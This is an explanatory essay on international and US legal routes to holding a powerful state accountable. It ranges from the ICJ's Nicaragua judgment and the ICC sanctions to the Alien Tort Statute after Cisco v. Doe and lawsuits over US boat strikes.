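The International Court of Justice in The Hague is the main court of the United Nations. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges. Only states can be parties to its cases, so the relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo could not sue there. The government of Trinidad and Tobago would have to sue for them, but its prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, publicly welcomed the first boat strike in September 2025.

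The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. Two governments may agree to submit an existing dispute, or they may both belong to a treaty that refers disputes about it to the Court. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory in legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. States often attach conditions to these declarations. The Court's annual report for 1991–92 lists 56 states that had made one. Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them, and it still is. If the parties disagree about whether they have consented, the Court decides.

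In its declaration of 26 August 1946, the United States kept the right to decide for itself which disputes were purely domestic. It excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty member that the decision would affect was also a party to the case. It also promised to give six months' notice before ending the declaration.

The UN Charter obliges the parties to comply with a judgment, but the Court cannot enforce it. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures. Any of the five permanent members can veto these measures, including one that lost the case. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment. A country that wins a trade dispute at the WTO can at least get permission to retaliate with tariffs.

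### Mines, contras and the fight over jurisdiction

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in 1979. The Reagan administration accused them of arming rebels in neighbouring El Salvador, and from 1981 it backed the contras, armed groups trying to overthrow the Sandinistas. In early 1984 ships began to hit mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

On 6 April 1984 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, notified the UN that the 1946 declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case at the International Court of Justice three days later. In a letter of 13 April, the American ambassador at The Hague argued that the Court had no jurisdiction and asked it to drop the case. On 10 May the Court refused and told the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, particularly by laying mines.

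The two sides then argued about consent. Shultz's letter did not help, because the Court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. The United States had a better argument about Nicaragua's own declaration, which Nicaragua had made to the Court's predecessor in 1929 but had apparently never finished ratifying. The Court decided that the declaration counted anyway, partly because official lists had included Nicaragua for decades without anyone objecting. Five of the sixteen judges disagreed. Nicaragua also relied on a clause in its 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States, and fourteen judges accepted that argument. On 26 November 1984 the Court concluded by fifteen votes to one that it could hear the case.

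The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. On 1 May it imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua and gave notice that it was ending the 1956 treaty. On 7 October Shultz ended the 1946 declaration altogether, this time with six months' notice. None of this ended the pending case, because a state cannot withdraw its consent once a case has begun.

### The judgment of 1986

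A state that stays away from the proceedings does not lose automatically. *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice's official summary of the judgment, explains that the judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded. They took account of a State Department pamphlet that nobody had formally submitted. They treated sworn statements by Nicaraguan ministers with great caution, except where these went against Nicaragua's interests.

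The judges applied one of the American conditions even though no American lawyers were present. By eleven votes to four, they held that the condition on multilateral treaties stopped them from ruling on breaches of the UN Charter, because the decision would affect El Salvador, which was not a party to the case. They instead applied customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Customary law also forbids using force against another state or intervening in its affairs, so the condition made little difference to the outcome.

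The judgment came on 27 June 1986. These were its main findings:

| Finding | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Collective self-defence did not justify the American actions | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Arming, training and financing the contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Attacks on Nicaraguan ports, boats and a naval base were an unlawful use of force | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
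| Laying the mines broke customary law | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Laying the mines broke the 1956 treaty | 14–1 | Schwebel |
| Failing to warn shipping about the mines broke customary law | 14–1 | Oda |
| The United States must stop at once | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |

The three dissenting judges were Stephen Schwebel of the United States, Robert Jennings of Britain and Shigeru Oda of Japan. The judges from France, Italy and Norway voted with the majority, so there were Western judges on both sides. Schwebel agreed with the majority that the United States had acted unlawfully by not warning ships about its mines. He dissented on self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua's arms shipments to the Salvadoran rebels had justified the American response. The majority held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an armed attack, and that only an armed attack allows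 a state to use force in self-defence.

The Court rejected Nicaragua's claim that the United States was legally responsible for the contras' crimes, and found that the contras remained responsible for them. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the contras' main force, but was not convinced that it had created the contras or planned all their operations. Nicaragua would have had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the crimes. This test makes it easier for a powerful state to avoid responsibility for what its proxies do.

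The judgment provided a form of accountability that had been missing in 1984, an independent finding of what had happened. The Court established that the president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, where the agency's agents had laid them, and that nobody had warned ships' crews. But it could not impose a penalty.

### The veto and the withdrawn claim

Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment. The United States vetoed one resolution on 31 July 1986 and another on 28 October. Each time eleven members voted in favour, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. On 3 November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for full and immediate compliance. Israel and El Salvador joined the United States in voting against it.

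The Court declined Nicaragua's request for an immediate minimum award of $370.2 million. It held that the United States had to pay reparations and that the Court would settle the amount if the parties could not agree. Nicaragua submitted its full claim in March 1988.

The outcome then depended on politics in Nicaragua. In February 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, who had American support. After their defeat the National Assembly passed Law 92 to preserve the judgment and the right to compensation, according to the Nicaraguan magazine Envío. But Chamorro's government needed American aid, and American officials pressed it to drop the claim. The Assembly then repealed the law.

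The Court wrote to both governments about a hearing on reparations. The United States did not reply, and Nicaragua said that it would be extremely inconvenient to decide at that time how to proceed. On 12 September 1991 Nicaragua renounced all further right of action (International Court of Justice, 1991). Its letter mentioned agreements with the United States to support its economic, commercial and technical development (*Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States*, 2017). The State Department's legal adviser sent a letter welcoming the decision (International Court of Justice press release, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*). On 26 September the Court removed the case from its list.

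Nicaragua may have gained more from the aid than it ever would have from its claim, in which case the judgment was of some use in bargaining. But the United States was able to settle the case by offering help to a country that its own policy had helped to impoverish.

### What the judgment changed

The first evidence that the judgment failed comes from Congress, which controlled the money for the contras. In March 1986 the House of Representatives rejected Reagan's request for $100 million by 222 votes to 210, while the Senate approved it by 53 to 47. The House reversed itself on 25 June, two days before the judgment, and approved the money by 221 to 209. The Senate voted again in August, seven weeks after the judgment, and the result was again 53 to 47, so if the ruling changed any senators' votes, it did not change the total. The aid became law in October, with $70 million of it for military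 purposes.

Congress later turned against military aid. On 3 February 1988 the House rejected a new request by 219 votes to 211. The judgment had been public for nineteen months, but other events explain the change far better. The Iran–contra scandal had revealed that officials secretly used profits from arms sales to Iran to fund the contras, the Democrats had taken control of the Senate, and the Central American presidents had signed a peace plan in August 1987. Still, five votes the other way would have reversed the result, and we can't rule out that the judgment influenced a few members.

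The mining is a more hopeful example, but the Court deserves little of the credit. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 on 10 April 1984, the day after Nicaragua filed its case and a month before the Court told the United States to stop. By the time of the vote, administration officials were saying that the mining had ended. Many senators were angry that the Central Intelligence Agency had not properly told them about it. The lawsuit probably added to the embarrassment, but press reports had already exposed the operation.

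The United States also made itself harder to sue by ending its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in April 1986. Until then, any state that had made its own declaration could invoke the American one. Later victims of American force lost this route to the Court because Nicaragua had used it successfully.

People who think the judgment mattered point to its effect on the law, since states and lawyers still rely on its account of when force is lawful. JURIST's *The Legal Case Against Trump's Military Intervention in Venezuela* (2026) uses it to argue that smuggling drugs across a border can hardly be an armed attack if supplying weapons is not. The rule did not restrain the United States, but it helped to bring compensation from Uganda, a weaker state. The Court drew on the judgment in 2005, when it ruled that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Democratic Republic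 of Congo. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, and Uganda paid the first instalment that year.

The result encouraged Nicaragua. Alain Pellet, a French lawyer who was on Nicaragua's team in 1986, describes the Court as part of the country's foreign legal policy. Nicaragua soon sued Honduras and Costa Rica over armed actions across their borders, and in later decades became one of the Court's most frequent litigants.

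Both views can be correct because they concern different effects of the judgment. The votes in Congress do not show that it changed American policy, but it gave smaller states a usable rule and more confidence in the Court. For outsiders harmed by a dominant state, the judgment's main benefit is an authoritative finding that they were wronged, which they can use in political arguments elsewhere.

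### China and the South China Sea

China behaved similarly thirty years later, which suggests that the United States was not a special case. In January 2013 the Philippines began a case over the South China Sea, where China claims rights across most of the water. Five arbitrators heard it under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined and which provides for compulsory settlement of many disputes. China had opted out of some categories, including disputes over maritime boundaries, and argued that the whole case fell within them. The tribunal disagreed, and China refused to take part.

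On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators unanimously ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the area's resources beyond the limits the Convention allows. They also found that China had unlawfully prevented Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. China declared the award null and void, and kept the artificial island it had built on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' economic zone.

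Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines twelve days before the award, set it aside while he sought investment from Beijing. After his visit there in October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen back to the shoal. The tribunal had said the fishermen were entitled to this access, but they got it through a bargain between the two governments, which China could reverse when relations worsened. A few years later, Chinese vessels were again driving off Filipino boats.

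In both cases the judges ruled against a permanent member of the Security Council that was by then refusing to take part. Both winning countries elected leaders who wanted money from the loser and had little interest in the ruling. Nicaragua did so nearly four years after its judgment, and the Philippines elected Rodrigo Duterte two months before its award. But the Philippines did not renounce the award, and Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, has invoked it often. Other governments have invoked it too, including the United States, which has never joined the Convention.

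### Closing the treaty routes

After 1986, states could still sue the United States under treaties with a clause giving the Court jurisdiction. The United States has since withdrawn from several of these treaties or clauses, usually after being sued under them.

Mexico relied on one such clause, in an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The convention requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate, and Mexico complained that American police had often failed to do so. In March 2004 the Court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row and had to review their convictions and sentences. That May the governor of Oklahoma commuted one man's death sentence, citing the ruling as one of his reasons. In February 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but a week later the United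 States withdrew from the protocol. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction bound the courts of Texas, which executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

This is a better record than in Nicaragua's case, since the executive tried to comply and the ruling probably helped save one man's life. But compliance would have required almost nothing of Washington, because it meant reviewing some criminal cases, not abandoning a war. The president also wanted to comply but couldn't make Texas do so, which is a different problem from a government that refuses.

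The next withdrawals came on 3 October 2018. That day the Court ordered the United States to ease sanctions on Iran that obstructed trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. Iran had sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship, and the United States announced on the day of the order that it was ending the treaty. It also announced its withdrawal from the optional protocol on diplomatic relations, which Palestine had just used to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

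The United States had relied on the same 1955 treaty and both optional protocols in its own case against Iran, after militants seized its embassy in Tehran in 1979. It won in May 1980, and Iran ignored the ruling. The hostages came home in January 1981 after the two governments negotiated a deal that unfroze Iranian assets. A great power that leaves these treaties therefore loses the ability to sue under them, but Washington evidently cares more about not being sued.

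### Sanctions on a court that does not need consent

A state can usually escape the International Court of Justice by ending its consent and waiting. This does not work with the International Criminal Court (ICC), a separate body that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the ICC can prosecute nationals of its 125 members for crimes anywhere, and anyone for crimes on a member's territory. The United States has not joined, but an American could still face charges for a crime committed in a country that has. Trinidad and Tobago is a member, but that alone does not give the ICC jurisdiction over the killing of its citizens at sea. The court would need another link, such as the boat being registered in a member state.

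The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on ICC officials, and President Biden lifted them in April 2021, according to the law firm Steptoe's article *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). That September the ICC's new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said his office would give low priority to alleged crimes by American forces in Afghanistan and concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State. He cited limited resources, so it is hard to tell whether the sanctions influenced him.

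President Trump restored the sanctions programme in February 2025 with an order covering any effort to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel, without their country's consent. The ICC had issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. Khan was sanctioned first, and the United States added judges, deputy prosecutors and Palestinian organisations over the following months. By early October 2026 it had sanctioned 17 people, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. On 9 October it sanctioned the ICC itself, which generally freezes the court's assets under American jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with it.

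A temporary licence allows most routine transactions until 7 April 2027. The State Department says it may adjust the licence depending on whether member states make progress on American concerns. Washington wants the ICC to have power only over nationals of its member states. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the licence an ultimatum that would let the Trump administration determine whom the court can prosecute. Human Rights Watch is a party to a lawsuit against the sanctions.

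US sanctions have affected how the International Criminal Court operates. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, citing the Associated Press and JusticeInfo, reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid staff part of their salaries in advance. Finding a bank is harder, and diplomats have discussed using the European Central Bank. A project giving victims medical care fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew. Libnanews' *CPI* reports that the court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials might not have been able to attend.

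The members had not given way when that meeting opened on 30 November 2026. Diplomats told Reuters that there were no concrete proposals to amend the court's founding treaty, and that blanket immunity for nationals of non-members was unlikely. But some privately thought the members could clarify when the ICC may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states, and one idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions. The ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, told the General Assembly that six states had notified the court of their withdrawal during the year covered by its report, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*.

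Here the power-holder is penalising the judge, the reverse of an accountability relationship, through banks and software companies that have no part in the dispute. Human Rights Watch reports that China, Russia and the United States have also issued a joint declaration stressing state consent and the immunity of officials. If three of the five permanent members agree on that, the Security Council will not protect the court.

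On the day the meeting opened, the ICC's trial of Duterte began in The Hague. The charges concern killings in his "war on drugs", not the South China Sea. The court could try him because the Philippines had been a member during part of the drug war and a later government handed him over.

### Could Venezuela sue?

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck military targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to New York for trial. The American ambassador to the UN called this a "surgical law enforcement operation", according to Millennium Post's *US capture of Maduro raises unease over legal framework*. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) finds no justification for the operation in international law, and the legal website Just Security calls it a clear violation of the ban on using force. The facts seem at least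 as strong as those Nicaragua had in 1984, because American forces openly carried out the attack themselves.

But neither route that Nicaragua used is open to Venezuela. The United States has had no declaration since 1986, and Venezuela has never had one in force. The other route requires a treaty that both countries have joined, that covers the raid, and that sends disputes to the Court. The United States has left both optional protocols, and it joined the Genocide Convention on condition that nobody could sue it there without its specific consent. A 1973 convention on crimes against heads of state allows disputes to go to the Court, but members can opt out of that clause. The convention also mainly obliges governments to prosecute or extradite attackers, so it would be a weak basis for a case about a government that carried out the seizure itself.

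Venezuela could still file an application and invite the United States to accept jurisdiction for that case alone, but the Court would take no further step unless Washington agreed. The Security Council met on 5 January at Venezuela's request, as the University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* recounts, but the United States could veto any binding measure. It is also unclear who would pursue a case, because Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela during a political transition. Nicaragua, by contrast, had a government hostile to the United States for the four years after the judgment.

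The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on the raid. This needs neither American consent nor Security Council approval, and it would probably produce a clear answer about the law. But the opinion would not bind the United States, and a majority of governments would have to be willing to antagonise Washington by asking for it.

Meanwhile, an American court has jurisdiction over Maduro. Chatham House points out that American judges will try a defendant however he was brought before them, so proving that the raid was illegal would not by itself set him free.

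## Foreigners in the dominant state's own courts: the Alien Tort Statute

From 1980, many foreigners who sued in American courts over human rights abuses relied on the Alien Tort Statute. In practice the statute hardly applied to the American government. If it had, the families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo would have had a judge whose orders the United States usually obeys, which Nicaragua lacked. Since June 2026, foreigners can barely use the statute against anyone.

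### A law from 1789

The First Congress passed the statute in 1789. Its 33 words allow federal courts to hear a foreigner's suit over a tort (a wrong for which a court can award damages) that breaks international law or an American treaty. The founders worried about offending foreign governments. In the 1780s a French diplomat was assaulted in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The French minister threatened to leave the country. The national government had no court for such complaints, and when it asked the states to open theirs, only one did. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) discuss these incidents because the justices disagree about what they imply.

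Lawyers distinguish a court's power to hear a kind of case (jurisdiction) from a person's right to sue over a particular wrong (a cause of action). The statute plainly grants jurisdiction but does not mention a cause of action. This hardly mattered for nearly 200 years because almost no one used the statute. Since 1980, judges have argued about whether they may take the right to sue from international law.

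### Filartiga and Sosa

In 1976 a Paraguayan police inspector, Américo Peña-Irala, tortured 17-year-old Joelito Filártiga to death. The boy's father, a critic of the government, believed this was retaliation for his politics. Peña-Irala later moved to Brooklyn, where Joelito's sister found him, and the family sued. In 1980 the federal appeals court in New York let the suit proceed. It held that international law forbids officials to torture, and that the Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners bring claims under that law in American courts. The family later won $10.4 million, but the United States had already deported Peña-Irala and they never collected it.

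Other victims then sued the former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić and an Ethiopian official who had moved to the US state of Georgia. In 1991 Congress passed the Torture Victim Protection Act, which gives victims of torture and the relatives of people killed without trial an express right to sue. It applies only to individuals acting with the authority of a foreign nation, so it does not cover Americans acting for the United States.

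The Supreme Court first interpreted the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). American drug agents believed that Humberto Álvarez-Machaín, a Mexican doctor, had kept a captured colleague of theirs alive so that his torturers could go on questioning him. In 1990 they hired Mexicans, including José Francisco Sosa, to kidnap the doctor and fly him to Texas. The Supreme Court allowed his trial to go ahead despite the kidnapping, but the trial judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. He then sued both Sosa and the United States for damages.

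Against the United States, Álvarez-Machaín relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for many of its employees' torts but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. He argued that his claim arose in California, where officials had planned the kidnapping. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because plaintiffs could trace almost any injury abroad to a decision made in the United States, which would leave the exclusion with little effect.

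His claim against Sosa, under the Alien Tort Statute, also failed. The Court said the statute created no rights to sue, but that Congress in 1789 would have expected judges to recognise a few. The English jurist William Blackstone had listed three offences against international law: violating a safe conduct (a promise of protected passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Judges could add a norm to these if it was as definite and widely accepted as those three and allowing suits over it was prudent. Holding someone for less than a day and then handing him to lawful authorities did not violate a norm that definite.

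### Kiobel, Jesner and Nestlé

The next three cases narrowed whom foreigners could sue. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians living in the United States accused Dutch, British and Nigerian oil companies of helping Nigeria's army attack protesters. The Court presumes that American laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so it dismissed the case. The Filártigas would have lost under this rule, since a Paraguayan had tortured a Paraguayan in Paraguay. The number of new suits then fell sharply.

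In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories alleged that a Jordanian bank had moved money for the groups responsible, partly through its New York branch. Jordan objected to the suit, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that foreigners could not use the statute against foreign corporations. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), men from Mali sued two American companies that bought cocoa from farms in Ivory Coast where, they said, traffickers had forced them to work as children. The Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States did not tie the abuse closely enough to the country for the statute to apply.

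After these rulings, plaintiffs had the best chance against an American company that had done something specific in the United States, and the plaintiffs in the next case were suing such a company.

### Cisco v. Doe

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the technology company Cisco Systems in 2011. They alleged that Cisco engineers in San Jose had designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to help the Chinese authorities identify Falun Gong members, and that officials used its data to arrest and torture them. All but one of the plaintiffs were Chinese nationals. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it did not customise its products for repression (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, 2026). The Justice Department supported the company.

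On 23 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, though the Court could have decided only whether a company is liable for aiding abuses that others commit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two reasons for the ruling.

One was foreign policy, because suits over violations of international law nearly always require an American judge to rule on a foreign government's conduct, even when the defendant is American. To hold Cisco liable, a court would have to find that Chinese officials had tortured people. Barrett found it hard to imagine a case in which a judge could safely conclude that allowing a new kind of claim would do no diplomatic harm.

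Her other reason was that the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress, which the Constitution empowers to define and punish offences against international law. In recent decades the Court has held that a judge may not create such a right if there is even one sound reason to leave the matter to Congress. Barrett said there would always be one in these cases, because the diplomatic consequences are always uncertain. She cited the 1991 torture act as a second reason, because it shows that Congress has already decided which victims may sue and whom. Her opinion did not change the law on Blackstone's three offences.

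Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson on this point, answered both arguments. She said courts could consider foreign policy case by case, and that this case would do little harm because Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China was not a defendant and had not objected, though it had in an earlier suit against Chinese officials. Refusing a remedy can also cause diplomatic trouble, as it did in the 1780s. The Philippines had urged American courts to hear the claims against Marcos.

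On the power of Congress, Sotomayor pointed out that the statute does not mention Blackstone's three offences either. If judges may infer those claims, it is hard to see why they may not infer others. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought foreigners could use the statute against Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, an offence outside those three. Sotomayor also noted that the torture act came 13 years before *Sosa*, so the justices who decided *Sosa* knew about it.

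Barrett replied that judges in 1789 believed they were finding the three old claims in existing law, not making them. That explains why early judges would have heard those claims, but not why modern judges may still hear those three and no others. Sotomayor has the better argument about what the First Congress expected. Barrett's position is easier to defend as a rule for judges today, since Congress could pass a law letting torture victims sue, though it has not done so since 1991.

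The Court ruled separately on the torture act, under which the one American plaintiff had sued two Cisco executives. Eight justices held that the act does not cover people who merely help with torture. It applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, which includes someone who orders it. Sotomayor, the only justice to disagree on this point, argued that a company that equips a torture chamber, or an informant who tells the torturer about the victim's weaknesses, also subjects the victim to torture.

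Lawyers may now try to interpret the offenses on Blackstone's list more broadly. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* suggests that some abuses in the fishing industry, or attacks on cargo ships, might count as piracy. The boat strikes would be a poor fit, because piracy traditionally means robbery or violence at sea by private people, not by a navy acting on its government's orders.

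### What the suits achieved

The defendants in these cases were Paraguayan, Filipino, Bosnian Serb and Ethiopian officials, a Jordanian bank, and oil, food and technology companies. Cases against the American government were rare and went badly for the plaintiffs. The statute therefore gave foreigners some power over their own rulers and over companies, but very little over the United States, whose courts they were using.

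Few plaintiffs won money. Sotomayor's dissent cited a 2022 study by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle in the *Cornell Law Review*, which counted 300 suits in the statute's history. Plaintiffs succeeded in 52, and courts dismissed the other 248. The 52 seem to include settlements, since the two figures account for every suit. Barrett cited the same study to show that few plaintiffs won a final judgment and many more obtained large settlements.

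A lower figure, six money judgments in about 300 suits, also circulates. The 300 matches the study, but the six appears in neither opinion in *Cisco*, and it cannot be a count of all judgments. Courts awarded damages at least eight times: against Peña-Irala, Marcos, the Ethiopian official, a Guatemalan general, a Haitian general and a dry dock in Curaçao that had used forced Cuban labour, and twice against Karadžić. Six might be right for a narrower group, such as suits that the defendant stayed to contest, because several of these men defaulted or left the country.

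Victims won two judgments against Karadžić totaling more than $5 billion but could not collect the money. Companies were more likely to pay. In 2009 Shell paid $15.5 million to settle claims that it had been complicit in Nigeria's execution of the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and other activists. The *Kiobel* plaintiffs sued over alleged abuses in the same region and period, but they lost in 2013 and got nothing. Jenner & Block thinks the threat of such settlements probably discouraged some abuses, and that *Cisco* removes that threat.

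The plaintiffs who came closest to holding the American state to account were three Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In 2008 they sued CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the US Army there. The case first reached a jury in 2024, but the jurors could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury awarded each man $14 million, and CACI appealed. The claims were for torture and cruel treatment, neither of which is on Blackstone's list, and federal courts apply new Supreme Court rulings to civil cases that are still on appeal. Unless the judgment was final by 23 June 2026, the right to sue on which it rests no longer exists.

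The plaintiffs sued the company, a contractor, because they could not sue the government. The jury heard about abuse in an American military prison but could order only the contractor to pay damages.

### What protects the government

Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has consented, a rule called sovereign immunity. Four federal appeals courts have held that the Alien Tort Statute does not contain that consent, as the United States pointed out in its June memorandum in the Trinidadian families' case. A foreigner therefore needs another law that does, and each such law has exceptions.

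One judge, Leonie Brinkema, disagreed in 2019, ruling that the United States has no immunity from claims that it violated the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture. CACI had wanted the government to share any damages in the Abu Ghraib case, but she decided in the government's favour on a separate ground, so the government did not have to pay.

Suing officials personally does not get around the government's defences, because under a 1988 law the government takes the place of an employee who was acting within the scope of the job. Nine Iraqis and Afghans who said American soldiers had tortured them sued the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld and several officers. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2011.

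The 1946 act excludes injuries in foreign countries, which defeated Álvarez-Machaín's claim under it. It also excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Victims' families sued under a separate law on government ships, but in 1992 an appeals court applied the combat exclusion to that law too, even though Congress had declared no war. The families did better through their government. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 Washington settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims.

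Courts also refuse to decide "political questions", meaning matters that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 2011 an American warship in a NATO force fired on Somali pirates who had seized a fishing vessel. The vessel's captain, Wu, whom the pirates were holding hostage, was killed. The Americans then sank the vessel with his body aboard, on the NATO commander's orders. His widow sued under three maritime laws (*Wu Tien v US*). The appeals court held that judges should not review tactical decisions in a military engagement, and that the government had kept its immunity for discretionary choices of this kind. Justice Department (2015) set out both grounds for the Supreme Court. A New York judge gave a similar reason in *Tarros S.p.A. v. The United States of America*, which concerned an American warship's actions off Libya, and added that the company could not use an American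 court to enforce the international agreements it cited.

The Trinidadian families can argue that their case differs from that of Wu's widow, who was questioning how a commander had fought actual pirates. The families are asking whether the government may deliberately kill people who, on their account, were not fighting anyone. But the court would have to decide whether an armed conflict exists, and the government will say that this decision belongs to the president.

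The last protection is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If a case cannot go on without the evidence, the judge dismisses it. Courts dismissed a suit for this reason when it was brought by Khaled El-Masri, a German whom the CIA had seized by mistake. In 2010 an appeals court ruled the same way, by six votes to five, against five men who had used the Alien Tort Statute to sue a Boeing subsidiary. The men said it had arranged the flights that took them to secret prisons. In the boat-strike case the government has so far said only that the claims "could implicate" the privilege.

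### The boat-strike cases

The suits in American courts concern two of the more than 240 deaths in the boat campaign. One reason is that the government has generally not named the dead, so before a family can sue, it has to work out that its relative was on a boat shown burning in a government video. Joseph phoned his wife on 12 October 2025 to say he had found a boat home. Two days later, according to the ACLU's *Burnley v. U.S.*, she and his mother saw reports of a strike on social media and kept calling him but got no answer.

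The families' original complaint relied on the Alien Tort Statute and on the Death on the High Seas Act of 1920, which lets relatives sue over wrongful deaths more than three nautical miles from the American shore. In its June memorandum, the government noted that a victory for Cisco would end the Alien Tort Statute claim. Cisco won 18 days later, and the families amended their complaint three days after that. *Cisco* does not affect the claim under the 1920 act, because Congress created it expressly. But that act covers only financial losses, so a court could compensate Joseph's wife and three children for the money he would have earned from fishing and farm work but could not award punitive damages against the government.

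The families also need the government's consent to be sued, so they rely on another law from 1920, the Suits in Admiralty Act. It requires a plaintiff to sue in the district where he or she lives, or where the ship or cargo is. The mother and sister live in Trinidad, and the government says no ship is involved. If the government is right, a Trinidadian family could not sue in any court in the country, even though an American family could sue over an identical strike. The government replies that Congress intended this result. In 1925 Congress passed the Public Vessels Act, which lets foreigners sue in any district over harm done by government ships, but only if their own country would let Americans bring a similar suit.

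Most drones in the campaign reportedly come from American naval vessels. If the one that hit the boat did, the 1925 law might let the families sue in an American court, but they would have to show that an American could bring a similar case against Trinidad and Tobago.

The government also objects that only the legal representatives of the dead men's estates may sue. The case is on hold until proceedings in Trinidad are complete, after which this objection should no longer apply. Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* describes immunity and jurisdiction as harder questions than the merits.

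In December 2025 the family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, petitioned an international body, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. His relatives say Carranza, a 42-year-old father of four, was fishing for tuna and marlin when an American strike killed him on 15 September. President Trump said the strike had killed three "narcoterrorists" and left bags of cocaine and fentanyl floating in the sea (Democracy Now!'s *Alejandro Was Murdered* (2025)). The commission can find a state responsible and recommend compensation. Its findings do not bind the United States (Guyana Inquirer's *‘Inevitably difficult’*), which also does not accept the jurisdiction of the related court (Lawrence Journal-World's *Family of Colombian man killed in U.S. strike in the Caribbean*).

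Survivors brought the second American suit. On 16 November 2026 the crew of an Ecuadorian fishing boat, La Negra Francisca Duarte II, sued in Pittsburgh over an attack on 17 March. They say two armed drones from an American-operated ship set their boat on fire and badly burned two men. They say armed personnel, some wearing American flags or Coast Guard vests, then held most of the crew hooded and bound on a metal deck. The crew want $5 million and an order ending the strikes. No hearing date was known on 21 November, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026). The fishermen also live abroad, so the government can make the same argument about where they may sue.

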